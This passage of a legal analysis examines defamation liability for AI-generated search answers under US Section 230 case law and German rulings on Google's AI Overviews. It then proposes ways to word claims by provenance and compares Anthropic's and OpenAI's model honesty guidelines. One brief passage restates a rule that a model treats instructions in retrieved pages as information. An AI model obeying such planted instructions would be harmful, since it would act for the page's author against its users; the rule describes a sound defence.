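Other courts have ruled the opposite way. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim because sorting and arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, just as a newspaper editor decides which articles go on the front page. In July 2025 a New York appeals court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reached the same result in *Patterson v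 Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit by relatives of people killed in a racist attack in Buffalo, reversing a trial judge who had refused to dismiss the claims. According to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025), the divided court treated recommendation as publishing under Section 230 and also as an editorial decision that the First Amendment protects. On that view, even if the arrangement is the companies' own and Section 230 does not apply, the First Amendment still protects them.

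*M.P.* and *Patterson* help a search company only a little. Both courts protected the selection of posts that other people had clearly written, so neither ruling covers a sentence that the company's system composed. The First Amendment part of *Patterson*'s reasoning also helps less with a written answer, because the First Amendment protects editorial choices far more strongly than it protects false statements of fact about people. The company's position would be even worse under *Anderson*, because if choosing a video is the company's own expression, composing a paragraph surely is too.

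### Advertisements that Meta's tools wrote

The closest ruling on AI-written text came on 24 March 2026 from Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had lost money on shares in a Chinese company after clicking on fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of these appeared to show well-known financial figures offering stock tips. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints long extracts from the decision, which concerned three tools Meta offers to advertisers:

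- Flexible Format chooses which of an advertiser's images to use, the layout and where the advertisement appears.
- Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures, text and other parts into new combinations.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text.

According to the complaint, the fraudsters used the tools to produce at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring one Bank of America strategist. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had prompted Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking people whether they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". Some results repeated the phrase, while others had new lines, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the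 tool wouldn't have written these lines without a prompt, but said "that language is still the creation of Meta". He let the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud proceed.

In the experiment, the model repeated the journalist's figure of 10% and invented the claim of a "proven system". An AI Overview that repeats an accusation from a web page is like the advertisements that repeated the 10%, and Seeborg's point about new language doesn't apply to it. An overview that adds a conviction to the accusation is like the advertisements that claimed a "proven system". Google's position would then arguably be worse than Meta's, because the fraudsters wanted a false advertisement, while a person who searches for Jones's name hasn't asked for anything false.

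On the same day, Seeborg dismissed another suit about fraudulent stock advertisements, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whom the advertisements falsely showed endorsing the shares, and they accused Meta of facilitating the spread of the advertisements. Smith, Mottahed and Fisher (2026), in *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*, present the two cases as a sign of how the protection is evolving. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter cite *Suddeth* for the rule that a tool that only helps an advertisement reach more people is neutral, even if the company knows that fraudsters use it.

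They also criticise *Bouck*, arguing that a generative tool works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and so, by the logic of the earlier cases, should also be neutral. They add that Seeborg could have found that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements without calling the text Meta's own creation. The distinction matters because someone who helps with another person's wrong is usually liable only if they knew about it, while the creator of a false advertisement can be liable without knowing that it is false. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) objects to a different holding, that Meta might have known of the fraud because its automated review had passed such implausible advertisements. The advertisements could have passed that review without any human at Meta seeing them.

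*Bouck* decided whether the case could continue. Seeborg assumed the complaint was true, and other courts don't have to follow the decision.

### Can a disclaimer stop an answer from being a statement of fact?

In the libel cases about chatbots and overviews, the defendants have relied more on their disclaimers than on Section 230. A disclaimer might mean that no reasonable reader would take the text as stating a fact, in which case the text can't be libellous. It might also show that the company was not careless or malicious in publishing the text.

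Both arguments succeeded in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia judge decided in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case. The journalist had seen OpenAI's general warnings. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he soon confirmed that the accusation was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false, and had suffered no harm that the law would compensate him for.

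A disclaimer is much easier to defend here than it would be for most searches, because the only reader was a professional who had the real document, received specific warnings and didn't believe the text. Someone who glances at an AI Overview has usually done no research of their own and rarely opens a source.

Google has nevertheless made the same argument about overviews. In January 2026 it told a federal court in Illinois that ordinary users wouldn't believe overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). The plaintiff, James Keene, is an author whose work as an undercover FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google stated that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". He alleges in his complaint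 that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. If that is right, the words "according to Wikipedia" shouldn't help Google under Section 230, because Wikipedia hadn't provided the claim that Google attributed to it.

In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of Keene's suit to proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint in October, adding further overviews that he dates from June to September 2026. He also alleges that Google privately apologised for the first errors. Nobody has yet proved any of these allegations.

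If a court accepted Google's argument in full, no overview could ever libel anyone, however many people believed it. A notice that AI "may include mistakes" doesn't stop the text from stating facts, just as an author's admission of errors in a preface doesn't stop a book from stating them. Google also tells the public that its overviews show information backed up by top results, which encourages the reliance that Google denies in its argument.

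### Starbuck v. Google

The most detailed American opinion so far on a search company's AI output is *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. In it, Adams (2026), a judge of the Delaware Superior Court, refused on 24 July to dismiss a libel claim by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist. Starbuck lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and an account of a shooting. Google does not contend that the statements are true, and it accepted for the purposes of its motion to dismiss that an AI output can be defamatory.

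Section 230 was not among the three grounds on which Google sought dismissal:

- Publication. Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who received the statements, and that its warnings would have kept any reasonable person from relying on them.
- Actual malice. The parties agreed for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Google argued that he had alleged no facts to show this, and again cited its warnings.
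- Damages. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and required him to describe the harm he had suffered, which he had failed to do.

Adams rejected all three. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, and Adams read the complaint generously. In it, Starbuck mentions two people who had asked him about accusations they got from Google's AI. He also claims that false statements had reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that comes from the AI. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output after calling so many others false. Adams answered that the court couldn't assume in Google's favour that the AI never told the truth. A chatbot ordinarily has no access to such records, so the number may well be as fictitious as the accusations, and Starbuck will have to find real recipients.

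Adams declined to rule on the warnings yet. The complaint didn't mention them, and the judge didn't know what they contained, how prominent they were or who had seen them. *Walters* was not a precedent for dismissal because the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including an expert's account of the warnings that Walters never rebutted.

Actual malice concerns what someone knew, and a company knows something only through its people. Starbuck will eventually have to show that those responsible for the publication acted with malice, but nobody at Google reads an overview before a user does. A public figure therefore has little chance of proving malice over the first false answer, but a better chance over answers that follow a complaint. Starbuck says that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the statements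 on his list appeared. Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and that the responsible people did nothing. Keene's case also rests on complaints to Google.

Section 230 therefore matters a great deal in practice, even where a company expects to win on malice. If it applied, the letters would make no difference, because a service keeps its protection after notice. If it doesn't, a company that keeps generating an accusation after a warning is exposed to liability, and may have to find a way to stop a model from repeating the claim in different words.

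Google's reasons for leaving Section 230 out of its motion are unknown. It may raise the defence later, or it may have wanted to avoid a ruling that its AI answers are its own content, which later plaintiffs could cite. OpenAI and Microsoft, the first companies to face such suits, had not raised the defence against Walters or Battle by December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

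### What courts and Congress have left open

*Bouck* suggests that new, false language from a model is the company's own content. It doesn't settle how courts should treat an accurate summary of someone else's libel, or a false impression created by combining true reports. It's also unclear what happens when a user works hard to make a model produce something false. Law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as a kind of co-creators, an approach with no clear legal precedent. A Florida judge raised a more basic doubt in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) by declining to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

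After a Ninth Circuit ruling of 10 August 2026, appeals courts may take longer to decide whether a written answer is the company's own content. Meta had appealed immediately when a trial judge refused to dismiss several claims under Section 230. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) dismissed the appeals for lack of jurisdiction. Companies in the western states that lose an early argument over Section 230 will now generally have to go through the rest of the case before an appeals court reviews the point, and many will settle first. Cope (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that the cost will fall hardest on services without Meta's money and push them to remove users' posts. In the same month, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada case about whether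 it had designed its services to addict young users. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that the company relied on both the First Amendment and Section 230. Because that case is about product design, even a ruling on it might not clarify much about written answers.

Congress could decide the matter directly. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether. This would give Jones a claim over an invented conviction. It would also remove protection from an overview that correctly reported what a former employee had written, though a link to the same post would still be protected. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because smaller companies might withdraw useful tools, and prefers to let courts work through the details.

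Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that senators hoped to attach online-safety measures to the annual defence bill. Miers expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity, suited to text with several authors. Lawmakers who wrote one would have to decide whether a company should be liable for every sentence its model writes, or only for claims it can't trace to someone else.

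## Two German rulings on AI Overviews

Section 230 does not apply in Germany. When an AI Overview harms someone, German judges ask whether the text counts as Google's own content. Two regional courts considered this question in 2026. On 28 May, a court in Munich ordered Google to stop telling users that two publishers ran scams. On 1 June, a court in Berlin rejected a perfume company's complaint about lists of cheap imitations, partly because it didn't regard the lists as Google's own content.

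### When a company adopts someone else's content

In Germany, a person whose reputation is under attack can ask a court to order a *Störer* ("disturber") to stop. The claimant doesn't have to show carelessness, as they normally would to get damages. A direct disturber causes the harm itself, for example by publishing a false statement of its own. An indirect disturber contributes to harm that someone else causes, for example by hosting a libellous blog. It is usually liable only if it has neglected a duty to check the content, and that duty generally begins when someone complains.

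A company can be a direct disturber over a text somebody else wrote if it has adopted the text (*Zu-Eigen-Machen*, "making it one's own"). The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, set out the test in BGH (2018), a case about search results. A company adopts content if it has visibly taken responsibility for it. Judges decide this from the standpoint of a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, and should be cautious about finding adoption.

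This is close to asking whether the company vouches for the content, but the outcome depends on what an imagined reader would think, and judges may rely on their own impression of that. In an earlier case about Google's autocomplete, an appeals court in Cologne declined to commission a survey of users because its judges were themselves members of the audience.

European law also protects hosts, which are companies that store information for their users. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, a host isn't liable for users' information unless it knows the information is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. In the United States, Section 230 protects a company even after a complaint. Article 6 still lets courts order a host to stop an infringement, so it matters more for damages than for the orders the German claimants wanted.

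### The earlier cases on links and autocomplete

The claimants in the 2018 case wanted Google to stop listing pages that insulted them over their alleged role in an internet forum. The BGH ruled against them. It held that other people had written the pages and that Google didn't adopt their content as its own by having a program copy them into its index. Google would have had to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that anybody could recognise at first glance. The court's examples included child pornography, calls for violence and clear cases of mistaken identity. The insults were harsh, but they related to a real dispute, and Google couldn't easily tell who was in the right.

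The BGH gave two main reasons for this lenient rule. A search company normally has no relationship with the people who write the pages, so it can't ask them for their side. If it faced liability whenever it guessed wrong, it would also tend to remove lawful pages to be safe. Removing a link hides a whole article, even if only one sentence in it is unlawful.

Autocomplete is a harder case, because Google's program puts the words together. In BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics and its founder, R.S., sued Google. Anyone who typed the founder's name into Google saw the suggestions "Scientology" and "fraud". The Cologne court had ruled for Google, reasoning that the suggestions showed only that other users had searched for these words together or that the words appeared on linked pages. American trial courts accepted much the same argument.

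The BGH rejected it. Users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed, so the court read "R.S. fraud" as conveying that R.S. had something to do with fraud. The court held Google to what users would infer, although two words that don't form a sentence would hardly count as an assertion on Marsili's definition. It also held that the suggestions were Google's own content because Google's program had combined the words, so the host privilege of the time didn't apply.

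Google still wasn't liable for every false suggestion as soon as it appeared. In the court's view, developing the software was lawful, and Google could be at fault only for failing to take precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would have been unreasonable, so Google had to check only once someone complained. It then had to prevent similar violations. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to apply this rule.

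### "Yes" to a question about a scam

The Munich claimants were a publishing house that has twelve imprints and runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to people who typed in the shop's name. On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and that word brought up an AI Overview. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* translates its opening as "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices".

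The overview accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, demanding payments they had already made, and often changing names and web addresses to avoid identification. It also linked the publishers to other companies and advised readers on what to do. Six days later, another overview accused the shop of billing people after phone calls that never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning didn't mention either publisher, and a sworn statement denied any connection with that business.

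On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter, with a copy by email. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that an order was no longer necessary, but the court disagreed because Google hadn't formally promised to stop and couldn't rule out that its system would generate the accusations again.

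### Why the court treated the answer as Google's own

The court explained that the overview differed from an ordinary list because it evaluated the search results in its own words and arranged them under headings that none of the linked pages used. It opened with "Yes", affirming the accusation in the query, then described the features of the supposed scam and gave advice. The court held that Google had to accept the AI's output as its own because Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms.

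The court put more weight on the false connection between the publishers and the other companies, which no linked page had made. If Google had shown only search results, the law firm's warning would probably not have appeared, and certainly not as the first source, because it had nothing to do with the publishers. Google could not have been passing on anyone else's claim, which is a strong reason to treat the connection as Google's own.

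Google relied on both BGH rulings, and the court distinguished them. The 2018 rule protects search companies because they can't investigate disputes about other people's pages, but Google could check its overview against the source pages without contacting anyone. The BGH had also considered search engines essential for using the web, whereas people can find things without AI Overviews, as they did before Google introduced them. The other ruling concerned autocomplete, which suggests something to search for, while the overview formulated an answer. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence for this.

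The court left open whether Google's duty to check began only with the complaint. It didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. If a later court requires a complaint but not an obvious violation, the rule for overviews will be very close to the 2013 rule for autocomplete, under which the publishers would probably also have won.

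In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the court's theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary enough. The theory seems less unusual given that the BGH had already treated words combined by Google's program as Google's own content in 2013. Holding Google liable before anyone complains would be a larger departure, which the Munich court considered possible but didn't have to decide.

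### Links as a sign that someone else is speaking

Google's best argument came from the adoption test. It argued that a reasonable user sees the links beside the overview, understands that the text summarises other people's pages, and therefore doesn't take Google to be accepting responsibility for it. Google also argued that users could open the links to check, and knew not to trust AI blindly.

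The court gave several replies:

- The overview wasn't just a summary of other people's pages, because it contained a connection that none of them had made.
- People remain liable for a false statement even if a reader could discover by further research that it is false.
- German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines and online teasers that make a complete claim. The overview was complete in itself too, and contained nothing to suggest that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.
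- If everyone had to open all the links before believing an overview, it would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

Google argued that the links show whose claim it is and let users check it, and the second reply doesn't fully answer that. The first reply answers it in this case, but wouldn't apply to an overview that accurately repeated an accusation from a linked page. For such an overview, the court would have to rely more on the wording. A flat "Yes" followed by a link doesn't attribute the claim to anyone, and few users open the link.

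The court also considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never accused them of anything. If the falsehood wasn't obvious, Google wouldn't have to act either, and the publishers would have no remedy against anyone. As with the first reply, this argument applies to claims that the system invents. If an overview accurately reports someone else's accusation, the person accused can still sue the accuser.

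### Opinions, reviews and implied claims

Google objected that the sentences weren't its "assertions". The court's order covers both asserting the claims and spreading them, so it wouldn't necessarily have helped Google to say it had only relayed them. Each violation carries a fine of up to €250,000.

The court classed some sentences, including the opening accusation of dubious practices, as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than statements of fact. But it gave Google's freedom of opinion little weight because, in its view, an algorithm had generated the opinions and nobody had formed them as convictions. Williams and Bayne had doubted that a chatbot could speak for a company with no view on the subject. The Munich court nevertheless held Google responsible for the opinions because Google offers the system and can change it.

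Some of the accusations may have had sources. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about poor customer service and about subscriptions they had paid for but not received. The court replied that reviews by unknown users didn't prove the claims, and held that Google had adopted any such claims by putting them into its own words. This part of the ruling also applies to claims that have sources, not only to invented ones. Google might have done better to write "Some reviewers complain that the publisher doesn't answer letters", which would at least have attributed the complaint to the reviewers.

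The publishers didn't win on everything. The overview also claimed that they worked with a debt-collection firm. Google had to show that the damaging claims were true, but because this one wasn't particularly damaging, the publishers had to show that it was false. They hadn't, so the court allowed it. The court also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, since neither overview contained it and readers could at most have inferred it. Under German law, a court can ban an implied claim only if it is a factual claim and the text leaves readers no choice but to infer it. German courts will therefore be unable to ban much of what a written answer merely suggests.

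### Perfume imitations in Berlin

The claimant in Berlin, part of a perfume and cosmetics group, objected to what Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode showed when users asked for *Duftzwillinge* ("fragrance twins"), cheaper perfumes that imitate famous ones. The answers explained the term, listed imitations of the company's brands and linked to sellers. Some searches also brought up advertisements for imitations above the overview.

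The perfume seller relied on trademark and competition law. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected both claims. The competition claim failed because a search company and a perfume seller don't compete, and Google earned nothing from the links in the answers. The trademark claim depended on whether Google had itself used the brand names. Under EU law, a company uses a name only if it controls the use and the name appears in its own commercial communication.

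The EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that Google doesn't use a trademark when it lets advertisers book the mark as a keyword. In a later case, the court held that a retailer that also hosts other sellers may be using a mark if customers would think the retailer itself sells the goods. The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that anyone would connect Google with the perfumes in its answers in this way.

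The court also considered whether Google had adopted the text as its own. In the court's view, a reasonably attentive user recognises from the many links, snippets and preview images, and from the overview's place above the ordinary results, that Google has merely created a new format for search results. Google therefore didn't have to distance itself from the text. The court added that this would hold even if the AI didn't expressly refer to its source, because users don't expect Google to create content of its own.

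The last remark is hard to accept as a general rule. If the links show users that the content comes from others, removing them should make some difference. Without a cited source, users can't tell whether the model took "This perfume smells like that one" from a shop's website or made it up.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

The two orders are consistent, although The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* treats them as contradictory and the question of liability as wide open. A magazine that prints a list of imitation perfumes asserts that they smell like the originals, but it presumably doesn't use the trademarks to sell its own goods. The Berlin court could likewise have treated the overview as Google's own statement and still rejected the trademark claim. It also didn't have to consider false accusations.

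The reasons are harder to reconcile:

| Issue | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False claims that damaged two publishers' reputations | Brand names in lists of imitations |
| Source of the claims | No linked page contained the central connection | Websites that compared the perfumes |
| How a user sees the text | An answer that is complete in itself | Search results in a new format |
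| Who controls the content | Google, through its algorithms | Mainly the people who publish the pages |
| Notice | Given, and possibly necessary | Not part of the claim |

The Munich and Berlin courts disagreed about what the average user of AI Overviews thinks, and neither judgment cites evidence about real users. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes the core question in both cases as when a platform must treat AI output as its own statement. That fits the Munich case, but in Berlin the question was only one step in deciding whether Google had used a trademark.

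The courts disagree about control partly because the facts of the two cases differ. The Berlin court reasoned that an answer's content depends only on what other people have published and how well it fits the query. This may be roughly true of a faithful list of imitations, but it can't be true of the Munich case, which involved an accusation that appeared on no page.

Another case about reputation will therefore probably depend mainly on whether any source makes the damaging claim. Suppose again that a former employee writes that Jones stole from the till. If the overview adds an invented conviction, that claim is Google's under the Munich reasoning, however many links the overview shows. If the overview reports that a former employee accuses Jones, Google has a fairly strong argument that it only summarised a search result, and the BGH's caution about adoption supports this.

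The difficult case is an Overview that states "Jones stole from the till" and links to the employee's post. On the Berlin court's view, users would still see this as a search result. The Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews suggests that Google would have adopted the accusation as its own. Munich has the better argument, because adding a link to a flat statement doesn't turn it into a report of what someone else said. On that view, Google would have to show that the theft happened.

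### The professor in Aachen

A regional court in Aachen has since ruled on AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who was a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June 2026. In August a colleague alerted him to the answer AI Mode gave when someone searched for his name with the word *Freistellung* (release from duties). AI Mode said that the hospital had released him, that a court had convicted him of a crime and that he had been involved in several employment disputes. All of this concerned a different former professor.

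The doctor complained to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help. On 24 September, in case 8 O 268/26, the court banned all three versions of the answer the doctor had objected to. It followed the Munich court's reasoning that such answers are new statements which Google can check. It also relied on the fact that Google had known about the error and refused to act.

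The court thought Google could easily have checked the statements by confronting its own AI with the doctor's objections. The judges wrote that Google would then have found the statements were false. This is a poor test, because chatbots often back down when a user objects, whether or not the user is right. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a better test, and here it should have shown that the reports were about another man.

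The Aachen case supports the view that invented connections should be attributed to the company that generates them. It doesn't settle whether Google is liable before anyone complains, since the doctor had complained twice. Mistaken identity is also one of the BGH's examples of an obvious violation, so the doctor might have won even under the lenient rule for links.

### Google's appeal and other claims

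Google said in June that it would appeal against the Munich ruling, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. In a statement quoted in Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google described the case as one about "specific and narrowly defined errors", not about how overviews present web content in general. The order covers only particular accusations, but the court's points about the overview's wording, structure and advice would apply to many other overviews.

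No decision on the appeal appears to have been published yet. The court issued an interim judgment based on sworn statements and documents, without a full trial. Under German procedure, the appeal goes to the higher regional court in Munich and can't continue to the BGH. The BGH could rule on AI Overviews only if one of these disputes, or a new one, goes through ordinary proceedings.

Companies may also have a claim under competition law. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the Frankfurt Regional Court has accepted that false AI search texts can, under certain conditions, unlawfully impede a business. One concern behind such claims is that users find their answer in the AI summary and never visit the company's website.

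## How a model can mark what it relays and what it vouches for

Under the Munich court's reasoning, Google would be responsible for "Jones stole from the till" as its own claim, but it might not be responsible for an accurate report that a former employee accuses Jones. A search company can therefore control much of what it is responsible for through how its system words claims. The system would have to track how each claim got into the answer and word the claim so that readers can tell.

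### Six statuses a claim can have

Most claims in a written answer fit one of these descriptions:

| Status | What must have happened | Wording that marks it | Wording that often misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the system | The system tested the claim itself, for example by calculating | "3% minus 1% leaves 2 percentage points" | "Verified", without a word on what anyone checked |
| Supported by several independent sources | Sources that gathered their own evidence agree | "Two separate trials found more hair loss on the drug" | "Studies show", when five pages repeat one trial |
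| Taken from one source judged reliable | The system found one source and has a reason to trust it on this subject | "A trial with 1,000 patients in each group found" | A flat statement with a link after it |
| Relayed without judgement | The system found the claim but has not assessed it | "Dr Novak writes that the hair grew back, but this search found no study of recovery" | "Dr Novak explains that the hair grows back" |
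| Disputed | Sources worth considering conflict | "The trial found 3%, but the leaflet gives fewer than 1 in 1,000" | "Up to 3%", or "some experts disagree" |
| Inferred by the model | The model combined sources and drew a conclusion that none of them contains | "Together these suggest that the drug is the cause, though neither page makes that claim" | "Therefore", with a link to one of the sources |

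A company can easily claim too much by calling a sentence "checked". A program can confirm that the package leaflet contains the word "rare" without measuring how often people lose hair. If the company then marks the sentence "verified", readers will assume that somebody verified that hair loss is rare.

A second source adds support only if it has evidence of its own. Suppose a trial is four times as likely to find extra hair loss if the drug causes it as if it doesn't, and a reader starts at even odds. One trial that finds extra hair loss raises the odds that the drug is the cause to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second trial with the same result in different patients raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second source is instead a news article about the first trial, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Nine more such articles don't change them either, although ten links look like overwhelming support.

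A reply to a question implies that the person it quotes is worth listening to, so even an attributed claim such as "Dr Novak writes that the hair grew back" gives the patient a reason for hope. To avoid suggesting that it has assessed the claim and found it sound, the company has to add something such as "this search found no study of recovery".

The original answer's "usually reversible" has none of these statuses, since it probably came from the model's training. A patient may rely on that claim when deciding whether to keep taking a drug, so the system should look for a source and leave the claim out if it finds none. It doesn't need a source for common knowledge such as the capital of France.

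Marking some claims works only if readers know what an unmarked claim means. The sensible default is that the company vouches for anything it doesn't attribute or qualify, because readers already assume that people vouch for their own plain statements. If the company vouched only for sentences with a special badge, it could write most of an answer in flat statements and disown them later.

### The hair-loss answer, rewritten

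The original answer was "Yes, it affects about 3% of users and is usually reversible." Suppose that the trial had 1,000 patients in each group, and that the system has also found Dr Novak's page. A version with the statuses marked could run:

> The drug probably can cause hair loss. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, 3% of those taking the drug lost hair, against 1% of those taking a placebo. The drug's leaflet lists hair loss as rare, meaning fewer than 1 in 1,000 users, and I didn't find out why the figures differ. Dr Novak, a dermatologist, writes that hair grew back within six months "in most of my patients", but I found no study of recovery. It's best to ask a doctor or pharmacist before stopping the drug.

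"Probably yes" is an inference that the company vouches for. It comes first because the searcher asked a yes-or-no question. With 30 cases on the drug and 10 on placebo, chance is an unlikely explanation, so "possibly" would be too weak. An unqualified "yes" would be too strong, because there is only one trial and the leaflet gives different numbers.

The next sentence takes its figures from one source judged reliable. It adds the placebo rate and replaces "affects" and "users" with what the researchers observed in their own patients. Stating the size of the trial takes six words, but it lets a reader who knows some statistics judge whether "probably" is justified. A link belongs directly after this sentence, so that readers don't think it also supports the claim about recovery.

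The sentence about the leaflet shows that the sources disagree. The system could have hidden this by writing "up to 3%", which is consistent with both sources but would have given the patient almost no information. Few people know that "rare" has a fixed meaning in European leaflets, so the answer includes it. The system writes "This search didn't find out" rather than guessing why the sources differ. That is a claim about the system's own work, which the company can check in its records and has to vouch for.

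Dr Novak's observation replaces "usually reversible". Quoting "in most of my patients" limits the claim to the people Dr Novak treated, and readers learn from the rest of the sentence that nobody seems to have tested it more widely. The wording is "this search found no study" rather than "there is no study" because one search can't establish that none exists.

The advice at the end is the company's own, meant for patients who might take "probably yes" as a reason to stop today. The answer leaves out the forum post because adding "some users also report it" would make the evidence look broader than it is.

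This version is about 85 words, much longer than the original but still a short paragraph. For a phone screen, the company could cut it to about 35 words: "Probably yes. In one trial, 3% lost hair on the drug and 1% on placebo, but the leaflet lists it as rare. This search found no study of recovery. Ask a pharmacist before stopping." The shorter version drops Dr Novak's claim, which the patient needs least because the company can't assess it. It keeps the placebo rate and the statement that the search found no study of recovery, because readers would draw a different conclusion without them.

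### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Model developers now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intentions for its model Claude. They concede that Claude may not always live up to the document.

Under the constitution, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when that means disagreeing with official bodies. It should never try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or "misleading implicature". This would rule out giving the 3% without the placebo rate, even if the sentence were accurate. Askell and colleagues also object to vague answers given only to avoid controversy, which they call "epistemic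 cowardice".

Askell and colleagues count search results as "conversational inputs", together with shared documents and the output of software tools. Claude should use judgement about all of these. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool, for example, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. If a retrieved page contains an instruction, Claude should treat it as information about the page and not as an order.

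The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. They don't apply to performative ones, such as a persuasive essay a user requested, because both sides know the essay doesn't express Claude's views. If a worried patient asks about recovery and Claude replies, "Dr Novak writes that the hair grew back," the reply fits neither category well. Claude sincerely asserts that Dr Novak wrote this, but not that the patient's hair will grow back. Yet the patient hasn't agreed to treat the reply as a performance and will probably rely on it.

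The constitution's closest example is tarot. Claude may explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, since the context makes clear that it is answering within the framework of tarot. But a patient who asks whether her hair will grow back isn't asking within Dr Novak's framework. If Claude believed Dr Novak was wrong, the ban on misleading implicature would stop it from passing on the claim without comment. Often, though, a system has no view of a claim it has just retrieved, and the honesty rules don't settle what it should do then.

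Whether a model believes a claim is also a poor guide to whether the claim needs a source. If a model learned in training that this kind of hair loss is usually reversible, and believes it, the model can sincerely say so. But the patient still wouldn't know that none of the pages cited beside the answer mentions recovery.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

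The ranking doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −10 and −30 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. Answering confidently is better than hedging if

10p − 30(1 − p) > 8p − 10(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed about 91%. Hedging beats silence once p is above about 56%. For a question about a drug, mistakes matter more. If the two wrong answers cost 30 and 100 points, the model needs to be about 97% sure to drop the hedge and about 79% sure to answer at all. OpenAI gives only the order, so a developer could defend very different thresholds.

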